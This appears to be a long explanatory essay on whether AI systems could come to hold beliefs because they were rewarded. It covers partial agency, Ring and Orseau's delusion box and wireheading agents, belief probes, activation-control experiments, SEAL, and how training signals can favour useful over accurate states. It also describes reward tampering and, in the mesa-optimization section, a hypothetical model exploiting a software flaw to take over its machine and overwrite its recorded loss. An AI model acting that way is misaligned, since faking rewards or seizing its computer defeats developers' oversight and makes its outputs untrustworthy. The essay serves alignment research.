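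Demski's tentative answer is that selection produces restraint by default. An agent learns by doing roughly the same thing many times and getting feedback on each attempt. The feedback mostly reflects that attempt, so learning does little to encourage behaviour that pays off only in later ones. Demski argues, for instance, that training a system to make separate predictions gives it little incentive to spoil one to make the next easier. Evolution can be similarly short-sighted, because it favours a gene that helps its carriers outcompete their rivals even if the gene's spread leaves the whole population worse off. If Demski is right, nobody has to keep blocking the unused channels, because learning never produced behaviour that uses them.

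This explains only part of the barrier. A comforting belief brings comfort immediately, so reward-driven learning should encourage it. Something else has to prevent that, such as the separate learning signal that Byrnes and Alexander propose for the brain's world model.

Demski describes the post as "very rough intuitions" and says that the concept of partial agency is probably confused. He does not claim that all learning produces restraint, and he thinks some methods might approach full agency. He also finds it odd to call an agent "partial" merely because it refuses to tamper with its own reward.

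Readers also objected in the comments. One argued that a system able to reason could work through this argument itself and, if it cared about overall outcomes, would notice the unused channels and start to use them. Another thought that full agents might be simpler than partial ones, in which case learning could favour them. Demski replied to the second objection by suggesting that learning could still favour restrained agents in the long run if it continued to penalise unrestrained ones. He also limited his claim to cases where the rules of the game stay fixed, and accepted that a very intelligent creature, such as a human, can change the rules.

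The owner of Rinard's machine has a button that produces beliefs. Her ancestors never had one, so even if her inability to believe for a reward evolved, natural selection had no opportunity to favor a desire to keep that inability. She will have to decide whether to press the button by considering what she cares about.

One of Demski's commenters thought people want accurate beliefs only for the sake of other goals. Demski agreed that accuracy serves other goals, but thought this didn't explain why someone pursuing accuracy changes her beliefs instead of the world. The commenter's point matters more for the owner of the machine. If she wants accuracy only because it is useful, she is in the same position as the walker and should give it up whenever a belief would benefit her more than its error would harm her.

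### The delusion box

What an agent cares about also decides the outcome of a thought experiment about machines that can control their own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study idealised agents based on AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run such an agent exactly, but the model lets us ask what an extremely capable agent would do.

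Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent writes the program that the box runs. At first the box passes on each observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, which differ mainly in what they try to maximise.

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations, so an agent using a box that controls those observations would program it to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Suppose the agent gives probability *P* to having such a box and expects an average reward of *r* if it has one and leaves it alone. Its expected average reward is then at least *P* if it uses the box and at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*) if it doesn't, where the upper bound assumes it would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use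 the box, at the latest, once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is one half, that threshold is two-thirds.

A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, and its observations determine whether it has succeeded. If faking those observations is quicker than achieving the goal in the world, it programs the box to display the shortest series that would count as success. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to display something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros.

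A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. The box shows the agent only what the agent has programmed it to show, so once the agent knows the box exists, it can learn more from the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal version of this agent, which already knows what its actions will lead to, would not use the box consistently, and they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn this. They give arguments for these results but do not claim to have proved them as theorems.

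Unlike the walker's pill, the box changes what an agent observes but not how it reasons. The reinforcement-learning agent can alter the reward and leave its other observations unchanged, so it need not believe anything false about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves, but the goal-seeking agent may still know that it has achieved nothing outside the box. It uses the box because its utility depends on what it observes.

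In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agents' code, so a reinforcement-learning agent can collect its fake reward only while its code remains intact. They argue that, in a simplified case where the agent still receives accurate information about the world, its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs to learn about the dangers around it to live longer, but every surprising fact is a prediction error. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding or removing threats, and then retreat into the box. Like the walker, these agents seek information about the world only when ignorance would be too harmful to them.

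*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a different design, based on a 2012 paper by Bill Hibbard, in which the agent's utility depends on the state of the world according to its model rather than on its observations. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats did in an experiment with electrodes in their brains.) The agent gains nothing by faking an observation, because its model still represents the world behind the fake. This requires an accurate model, but according to the page, an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself while trying to dry her hair.

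This design resembles the walker's foresight, since she too judges the crossing by her current beliefs about the bridge. An agent with this design would refuse to take a pill for a prize of 5 if the pill would send it onto the bridge. But if the agent valued a prize of 50 as the walker does, it would take the pill for that prize and end up with a wrong model of the bridge.

The knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to take the pill, whatever the reward, because it values neither comfort nor prizes. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it might be no safer at the bridge, because being unable to predict whether the planks would hold could be a reason for it to step onto them. Ring and Orseau do expect the threat of death to make it more timid.

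## When an AI system is trained, what corresponds to belief and to the will?

Each of Ring and Orseau's agents has a set of possible environments, a utility function and a rule for choosing actions. Anyone who reads the definition can see what such an agent takes to be true and how it chooses. A language model has no parts with these labels. If it has beliefs, they are somewhere in its parameters and in the numbers it computes from them, and more than one thing could correspond to the will.

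### What could count as a belief?

The simplest argument against language models having beliefs is that they only predict text. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

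If this reply is right, language models could have beliefs, but it doesn't follow that any do. Researchers can find out what a person thinks by offering bets, since someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Bets may not work on a language model, which can't collect winnings and may not want them. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to predict, for instance, whether the sentence the model is processing is true.

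Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for counting a representation in a model as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. One is accuracy on questions the model ought to get right, because true beliefs would partly explain the model's success. Accuracy alone is a weak test, however. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that seemed to pick out true statements, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

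The representation should also be coherent. A probe should give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same reading when its two halves are swapped, and it should give a low reading to the denial of anything it rates highly. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. For example, the probe should not give high readings both to "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and to "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd". But a probe that tracked another property, such as being what most Westerners believe, would also pass this test.

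Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this. The pattern that separates true from false statements about cities seems to change when the statements are negative. The last requirement is that the model use the representation. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, then ask it what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation as a belief.

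In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models represent the world. They cite a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes could predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief also requires stable dispositions to act on what one represents. They see some evidence in models' behaviour in games that models may have such dispositions, but they don't find it decisive.

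In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as a believer would, whatever internal mechanism produces those dispositions. Since a model may feel nothing, he defines "belief*", which leaves out consciousness. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so, relies on this when answering related questions, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and continues to behave this way unless it encounters new evidence.

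In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, and a few lines later cobalt, which is correct. He concluded that models of the time might believe* common knowledge but not much beyond it. Models have changed a great deal since, so the example is now more useful for illustrating his test than for judging what models believe*.

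Schwitzgebel also holds that a state can be a belief whatever its history. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a reason to think that history does matter. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but they hold, as Wedgwood does, that a belief is correct only if it is true. Pretraining shapes internal states only to predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, it would fully meet the standard of pretraining. A model with no other training might therefore have no beliefs, although later training that rewarded truthful answers could turn the same states into beliefs.

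If the standard for whether a state is correct depends on what training selected it for, believing for a reward looks impossible by definition. A state that training favoured because raters liked it would be correct when it pleased raters rather than when it was true, so it would not be a belief. Williams reached a similar conclusion about states that people adopt at will. But the same argument might imply that humans have no beliefs either, since natural selection shaped brains for leaving descendants. It also leaves open whether reward could produce a state that works just as a belief does, which matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers.

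A workable definition of "belief" can combine internal and external tests. A model believes a proposition to the extent that it has an internal state that marks the proposition as true across different wordings, uses that state to work out its answers and actions, and keeps it throughout a conversation unless new evidence appears. This definition doesn't require consciousness. The model's way of marking truth has to be accurate on the whole, but a particular belief can be false and can have any origin.

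### Training as the chooser

Alston's grades of control describe a person who decides to do something. In an AI system, the counterpart of that person might be the training process, the model running with fixed parameters, or a model that writes the data for its own further training.

Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to answer whether its kettle is safe, with a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The model computes a number *z* and says yes with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Its expected reward is *p*, which rises with *z* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* starts at 0.1, this rate is 0.09, so with a step size of 1, the first step adds 0.09 to *z* and raises *p* to about 0.108. After 27 such steps *p* is above 0.9, and the calculation is the same whether or not the kettle is safe.

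Training avoids the difficulty Hieronymi found in believing for a practical reason, because it doesn't have to convince the model of anything. The reward changes the parameters whether or not the model could recognise it as a reason. The model might come to believe that the kettle is safe, or it might only learn to say so, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic used to update the parameters.

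If the model does come to believe that the kettle is safe, it resembles one of Bennett's Credamites, who will themselves to hold a useful belief and then forget having done so. The model would hold the belief because the belief was rewarded, but its parameters would contain no record of the reward. If a customer asked why the kettle was safe, the model would presumably give reasons about the kettle and not mention the reward. Bennett invented the Credamites to think about human belief, so applying them to a model is an inference.

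Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, produced something similar on a small scale in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident. In other trials, he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. The model was then more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind.

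Models sometimes detect such tampering. In another experiment, Lindsey injected concepts into the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Under the best conditions he found, the models detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Researchers have also found that models can describe some tendencies they acquired in training. But a model could describe its tendency to praise kettles without being able to identify the reward for praise as the cause.

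The comparison fails because the Credamite wills his own belief. Gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters, has no foresight or intentions, and the model only produces the outputs that are scored. The manufacturer does have intentions, but it is like someone who slips a belief-producing pill into another person's drink.

Bennett also limited the Credamites to beliefs for which they already saw some evidence. Training is limited instead by what the model already tends to say, whether or not the evidence supports it. If the kettle model starts with *p* at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same procedure needs about a thousand steps to pass 0.9. In practice, training usually estimates the gradient from answers the model gives, and a model that says yes once in a thousand attempts rarely produces an answer to reward, though more training can overcome this.

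Training could therefore give models beliefs because those beliefs earned reward, even if involuntarism is true of every model and none can decide to believe anything. Byrnes and Alexander propose that the brain's world model has a separate learning signal, which may also protect people from acquiring beliefs this way. Language models usually have no such separation.

### Can a running model change its own states?

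After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, but its activations change with every word it reads or writes. Lindsey tested whether models can control their activations. He told them to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely their activations while writing the sentence matched the pattern for that word.

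All the models he tested, from the Claude 3 family to Opus 4.1, represented the word more strongly than a set of unrelated words when told to think about it. When told not to think about it, they represented it less strongly, but in most models some trace remained. In Opus 4.1 the word faded from the activations by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. These results are average strengths, not rates of success, and they varied considerably with the sentence and the word.

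Lindsey also tried an incentive, telling the model, "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded". The results were very similar to those for a plain instruction. When the model's reward instead depended on *Lindsey* thinking about the word, the effect was much weaker or absent, so the model was not just reacting to the word's appearance near a promise of reward. The incentive resembles Alston's offer, except that the reward was for a thought and not a belief.

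Other researchers disagree about how well models can keep a concept out of their activations. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept was harder to recover from a model's activations when the model was told to suppress it than when the prompt simply mentioned it, but far easier than when the prompt left it out. Kowalski and colleagues, by contrast, found that the instruction reduced a concept to the level it would have had without any mention.

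In all these experiments the prompt names the concept. A harder test is to give a model a score that depends on its activations and let it work out how to raise the score. This adapts neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a signal derived from it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models example sentences with labels computed from the models' activations, then asked for a new sentence to match one of the labels. They reported that the models could control those activations.

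Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could succeed by copying the pattern in its examples. If the examples with one label are all about helping people, it can write another sentence about helping people without any access to its activations. They therefore made the model repeat a single sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score on a scale from 0 to 100, without telling it how they computed the score. In some sessions the score rose with the reading of a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. In others it fell as the reading rose, and in the rest it was random.

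The version with true and false statements comes quite close to rewarding a model for believing something. To earn points, the model would have to make a fixed statement register internally as more true or less true. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. The sentiment probe's readings at the middle layer rose over the session whether higher or lower readings earned points. The probes were only 73.1% accurate on average, so they could have missed a weak effect.

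Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, separated the two explanations more carefully. When models wrote their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points by the twentieth turn and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. But when these models wrote sentences for other models to process, the other models' scores moved by similar amounts, so the writing models had apparently learned which sentences scored well.

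The researchers then inserted a fixed sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so that a model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, the score differed by at most 2 points between instructions to raise it and instructions to lower it. All ten were open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models might do better. Most of the 42 scores measured features with no obvious meaning, and the average reveals little about truth in particular.

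Ji-An and colleagues note that human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change, whereas the models' parameters were fixed during these experiments. It might therefore be fairer to compare the models with a person in the first few minutes of neurofeedback.

Even perfect control over a concept would not be control over belief. A model can hold "aquariums" in its activations while copying a sentence without taking anything to be true, just as a person can when picturing a pine tree. To test for belief, a researcher could promise a model a reward for believing that the United States is still a British colony. She would then check whether its internal marker of truth had changed, and whether its answers to related questions, such as who appoints American judges, had become consistent with the claim. She would need both checks because the model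 might give consistent answers by pretending.

Monitoring a belief is also different from being able to change it. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that models can often report on their internal belief states, and that their reports shift when researchers alter those states. Alston could report his belief that the United States is independent, but this did not help him change it.

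A running model has one ordinary way of changing what it believes, which is to take in new text. A model with a search tool could read fifty stories about violent socialists, as Byrnes imagined doing, and answer differently afterwards. For a standard model, the change would last only while the stories remained in the text it was processing.

### A model that writes its own lessons

To change its beliefs for longer, a model would need some influence over its parameters. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that gives a model such influence. They compare it to a student who rewrites her course material as notes before an exam. In their main experiment the model had to learn facts from short passages, as follows:

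1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that the passage implies.
2. The system trains the model on the self-edit, using ordinary prediction loss.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system compares several self-edits for the same passage and rewards the one that led to the most accurate answers.
5. The system trains the model to write more self-edits like the winners, and the process begins again.

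Zweiger and colleagues trained a model using two loops. The inner loop changed the model's knowledge of a passage, and the outer loop changed how the model wrote lessons for itself, called self-edits. They ran two rounds of the outer loop, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage.

Before any of this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage alone hardly helped (33.5%). Adding implications that it wrote without practice raised the figure to 39.7%, and adding implications from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, raised it to 46.3%. After the two rounds of practice, the model's self-edits raised the figure to 47.0%. When the model learned 200 passages at once, it answered 43.8% correctly.

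A second experiment used visual puzzles from a test of abstract reasoning. The self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles and how to set up the training, including how fast to learn. The share of self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20% without practice to 72.5% with it. This gain is more in skill than in belief, and the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a small model could solve them with the right training.

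SEAL's passage experiment has the form of indirect control over belief. The model writes notes on a passage, training on them later produces a new belief, and the system favours notes that lead to the rewarded belief. A person who reads only one side of a question may discount the evidence because she remembers selecting it, but SEAL's updated model answers without seeing the passage or its notes.

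The model has poor control by Alston's standard, which requires that attempts usually succeed. Its self-edits produced a net gain of only about a fifth of the answers it had lacked. Learning new passages also made it gradually worse at questions about earlier ones. Nothing in the reward encouraged this forgetting, so it resembles the side effects of people's indirect influence on their own beliefs.

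The model's choice is also narrow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program for changing a system, but that SEAL limits it to training data and settings, and applies these through a fixed procedure. Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages, the questions and the reward. The model also does not have to represent the reward to write a lesson that earns it, because the outer loop may have given it good habits, whereas Pascal's doubter knows that he is going to mass in order to come to believe.

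SEAL rewarded accurate answers, so it created no incentive for self-deception. But the answers had to match the passage, not the world, and a false passage would presumably have worked as well. The training loop does not require either kind of accuracy. If the kettle's manufacturer replaced the test questions with ratings from its sales department, the same procedure would favour whatever lessons made the updated model most likely to recommend the kettle. If those lessons changed the model's beliefs as well as its answers, this would be indirect control of belief for a reward, although the sales department would still have chosen the reward.

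Zweiger and colleagues suggest two extensions that would give the model a larger role in its own training. It could decide when to update its parameters, even while reasoning about a problem, and it could write its own test questions. A model that did both, and understood how its answers earned reward, would be much closer to a person who arranges to be convinced.

The table compares the three possible choosers with Alston's grades. The placements are inferences, since Alston devised the grades for people.

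| Grade of human control | Training process | Running model | Model that writes its own training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control (raising an arm) | Changes parameters directly, but decides nothing | Can hold a named concept in its activations; no demonstrated control over belief | None, because training has to follow the writing |
| Non-basic immediate control (opening a door) | No counterpart, since it has no intention to carry out | Can read new text and answer differently at once, for as long as the text is present | Possible in principle if it could start a quick update itself; in SEAL the system does this |
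| Long-range control (learning an instrument) | Many small steps towards a higher score, with no plan behind them | None that lasts, because its parameters stay fixed | The closest match: it writes lessons, and lasting changes follow |
| Indirect influence (picking up an accent) | Can change beliefs that nobody meant to change | Whatever it reads for other purposes may shift its answers | New lessons weaken what it learned from earlier ones |

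## Which training signals favour accurate internal states, and which favour useful ones?

Training can give a model a belief that nobody, including the model, chose. Whether that belief is accurate depends largely on how the training scores the model.

### Scoring accuracy and scoring confidence

Suppose a train is late 70% of the time, and a system predicts a probability *q* that it will be late. The system's prediction loss is −ln *q* when the train is late and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is on time, so its expected loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

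An answer of 0.7 gives an expected loss of about 0.611. Answering 0.9 lowers the loss on late days from 0.357 to 0.105, but raises it on punctual days from 1.204 to 2.303, so the expected loss rises to 0.765. An answer of 0.5 gives 0.693. The expected loss is lowest at exactly 0.7, so the system does best by reporting the true rate.

Now suppose a company selling insurance against delays trains the system with a reward equal to *q*. The answer that earns the most reward is then always 1, even if the train is late only once a year.

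Rewarding correct answers doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the system must answer "late" or "on time" each day, "late" is right on 70% of days, and each right answer earns 1 point. If the system answers "late" with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. Training will therefore make it answer "late" every day, and anyone who took its output probability for its degree of confidence would think it was certain. The system may or may not still represent the 70% internally, since the reward doesn't depend on that.

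A reward can also favour honest probabilities. If developers let the system state a probability and set the reward to the negative of the prediction loss, 0.7 is again the best answer. So the formula for the score matters more than whether engineers call it a loss or a reward.

### Changing the forecast or changing the world

A forecaster could also reduce its loss by making the trains easier to predict. In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that training gives a system little incentive to do this because of how it assigns credit. In supervised learning, a system trains on questions with known answers, such as which token comes next in a text. The training credits each answer only with the loss on its own question.

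Suppose that a forecast of 0.9 on Monday would lead the railway to cancel Tuesday's train, which would make Tuesday's question trivial. Honest forecasts give a loss of 0.611 on each day, or 1.222 in total. Exaggerating on Monday would raise that day's loss to 0.765 and cut Tuesday's to almost nothing, reducing the total by more than a third. But Monday's loss pushes Monday's answer back towards 0.7, while Tuesday's low loss reinforces only the ability to notice that the railway has cancelled the train.

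The exaggeration could survive if the same parts of the network happened to produce both answers. Demski thinks this would be fragile, because other parts, which he compares to parasites, could answer Tuesday's question just as well without taking the loss on Monday. Since these parts share the credit for Tuesday, the exaggerating parts may gain less on Tuesday than they lose on Monday. Parts that forecast without exaggerating on Monday would then gradually replace them.

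In the comments, Demski extends the argument to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted so far. A hypothesis can manipulate events only if it has enough weight to influence the official forecast. A rival that merely exploits the results avoids the drawbacks of manipulation, so it gains weight until the manipulative hypothesis has too little influence to continue.

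Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits an action for its effect on later rewards. If the railway's system were rewarded for accuracy each day, and training also credited Monday's forecast with Tuesday's reward, the system would earn more reward by exaggerating. The same measure of accuracy can therefore encourage honest forecasts under one training method and manipulation under another.

Demski's argument about credit concerns the effect of one answer on another question, but a forecast can also affect its own outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability *q* of a run on a bank makes the real chance of a run 0.2 + 0.6*q*. Supervised learning treats each outcome as fixed data, so it moves the forecast towards the observed rate until the two agree at 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.693. A system that took its own influence into account could reduce the loss to about 0.667 by forecasting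 0.2. The real chance would then be 0.32, so the forecast would be less accurate, but the outcome would be easier to predict.

Ordinary training does not find this answer, because it never calculates how changing the forecast would change the outcome. It works as if there were a stop-gradient between them, which is an instruction that prevents a training signal from changing a chosen part of a system or passing through a chosen connection.

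*Partial Agency* finds the same pattern in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player makes the best reply to the others' strategies and ignores that the others have reacted to hers. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who took the other's reaction into account could win more often by going straight more than she would in equilibrium, because the other driver would learn to swerve.

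### An optimizer inside the predictor

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai argued that supervised learning might produce a model whose goal is to keep down the loss value stored in the computer's memory. The model would give excellent answers for a long time, because that would be the easiest way to keep the number low. Once it understood the computer well enough, it might output a string of characters that exploited a software flaw, letting it take control of the machine and overwrite the number. Dai credited Alex Turner with raising the concern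 earlier.

Another commenter replied that training is more likely to produce simple goals. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which would have required them to understand genetics. Caring about a particular memory location likewise requires detailed knowledge of the computer. Dai answered that a model with a simpler goal would score worse if the training data were diverse enough, so enough training should eventually produce the goal tied to the recorded loss.

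A further comment described how a model could acquire this goal after starting with a good one, giving accurate answers. As the model learns more about itself, it learns that accurate answers always match the answers stored in the computer's memory, and its goal may shift from giving accurate answers to matching the stored ones. Continued training could even encourage the shift, because some stored answers will be wrong, and a model that aimed to match them would score better than one that aimed at the truth.

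Demski thought the sceptical reply was probably right, but he accepted that giving each answer credit only for its own case doesn't guarantee that a system will not interfere with the world. He had also noted in the post that his argument about parasites would not apply to an inner optimizer, because all the credit would go to one coherent structure and few other parts of the network would have enough information to exploit its work.

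Nobody in this exchange offered experimental evidence. The sceptical reply is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2019, because language models now learn a good deal about computers and machine learning from their training text. But a model can have information about a memory location without having any goal about its contents.

Even if Dai is right, his model doesn't believe anything for a reward. It needs an accurate understanding of the computer to tamper with the loss, and only its answers become unreliable. Likewise, Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward without being wrong about the world. The beliefs of Dai's model could suffer later, because training would no longer correct its mistakes once the recorded loss was stuck at zero.

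### Two terms in one update

Many systems learn from both prediction loss and reward. Suppose that one internal state, *h*, feeds both the part of a system that makes predictions and its policy, the part that chooses actions or outputs. If the two signals train the system together, each step changes *h* as follows:

change in *h* = *a* × (the direction that lowers prediction loss) + *b* × (the direction that raises reward)

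The numbers *a* and *b* set the strength of the prediction and reward signals. If Byrnes and Alexander are right about the brain, *b* is close to zero for its world model. Language models are usually trained on prediction first and reward second. Developers have often dropped the prediction term by the time reinforcement learning begins, and then nothing corrects a distorted state against the data unless they add a way to do so.

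If the train forecaster is trained on both prediction loss and a reward equal to its forecast *q*, the forecast settles above the true rate of 0.7, however small the weight on the reward. As with the kettle model, *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the internal number that training adjusts. The prediction term is 0.7 − *q*, which pushes *q* towards 0.7. The reward term is *q*(1 − *q*), which is always positive and so pushes *q* up. With equal weights, the two balance when 0.7 − *q* + *q*(1 − *q*) = 0, or *q*² = 0.7, so *q* settles at about 0.84. If the reward has five times the weight of the prediction loss, *q* settles at about 0.95, and with a tenth of the weight it settles at about 0.72.

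The two terms agree when the system needs the truth to act well. Suppose the railway uses *q* to decide what share of its spare buses to send to the station, and the reward falls with the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome (1 for late, 0 for on time). Both terms are then zero when *q* is 0.7.

An action often depends only on whether *q* is above some threshold. If the railway sends a bus whenever *q* is above 0.5, then 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 all lead to the same action and the same reward. So the reward term is zero, and the prediction term alone moves *q* to 0.7. Without the prediction term, *q* could drift anywhere above 0.5 without changing the reward.

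The terms conflict when the reward depends on the state itself, as with the insurance company. They can also conflict because the policy is faulty. The walker's bridge, for example, has a 0.6 chance of holding and is worth crossing only if that chance is above about 0.91. Suppose a robot's policy is too bold, so that it usually crosses at a credence of 0.6 and less often at lower credences. The reward term will then push the credence down, because a robot with a lower credence crosses less often and so falls less often.

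It would be better to make the policy more cautious, but the reward favours any change that prevents the crossing, whether in the policy or in the belief. If the belief changes, the robot will give the wrong answer when an engineer asks how likely the bridge is to hold.

A developer can remove the reward term by placing a stop-gradient between the policy and *h*. The policy still reads *h*, and reward still trains the policy, but reward no longer changes *h* directly. The robot's credence returns to 0.6, and the policy itself has to learn to be cautious.

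Reward can still affect the system's beliefs indirectly. The policy chooses what the system observes, so it may learn to seek out one-sided data, which then changes *h* through the prediction term. A person does something similar when she reads only articles she expects to agree with. The policy may also learn to treat a credence of 0.7 as if it were 0.9. The system would then resemble Alston's football captain, who acts on an assumption he doesn't fully believe.

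A standard language model has no clear boundary between beliefs and policy, so a developer would have no obvious place to put the stop-gradient.

### Models that keep only what affects value

The railway's threshold shows that a system can earn full reward while being wrong about details that don't affect its decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. The model predicts rewards and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states.

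To judge a policy, such an agent estimates its value in each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. It starts with any guess *v* about these values and improves it repeatedly with a rule called the Bellman operator:

*T*<sub>π</sub>*v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′)]

Here *A* is the action that policy π chooses in state *s*, *r* is the reward for that action, *S*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. The new estimate is therefore the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

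Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v* if the Bellman update gives the same result under both models for every policy and every function in those sets. An agent that uses only these policies and functions will plan identically with either model.

A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong. Suppose an investment pays either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. A model that always predicts a payment of 5 gives the correct expected value, so it is value equivalent for an investor who cares only about the average, even though a payment of 5 never happens. If the investor must also evaluate a second function, which is 1 when the investment pays nothing and 0 otherwise, the model is no longer value equivalent, because it gives an average of 0 for this function when the true average is 0.5.

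Grimm and colleagues proved that, in general, adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models. If every possible policy and function is included, only the true model is left, provided the agent can represent it. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the table of probabilities contains 360 free numbers. Their formula implies that, if the policies and functions are suitably independent, matching the truth for 4 policies and 5 functions leaves at most 200 of those numbers free, and matching it for 4 policies and 10 functions leaves none.

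An agent with limited capacity might be better off with less than the whole truth. For example, a small model might be learning a game in which a ball falls in front of a large flickering advertisement. Only the ball affects the score, but prediction loss may lead the model to spend most of its capacity on the advertisement, because that accounts for most of what changes on the screen. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model with the lowest prediction loss may not be value equivalent, even when the agent could have represented one that was. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that classical methods learn a model without regard to how the agent will use it, so they may represent irrelevant aspects of the environment.

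Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in small test worlds, including a four-room maze, a game of catch and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The agents collected data by acting at random, learned a model from it, planned with the model, and then acted in the real environment. In the maze and the game of catch, when training used the values of real policies, agents trained for value equivalence did better than the others at every model size tested. The advantage was largest for the models with the least capacity.

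The researchers suggest that the same principle explains the success of several larger systems, including DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play board games and video games. On their reading, MuZero learns its internal states together with a model that only has to predict quantities useful for planning, such as values. They think it may have outperformed similar systems because it trained on many policies and functions at once, which left fewer ways for its model to be wrong. They describe this account as a conjecture that leaves out many details.

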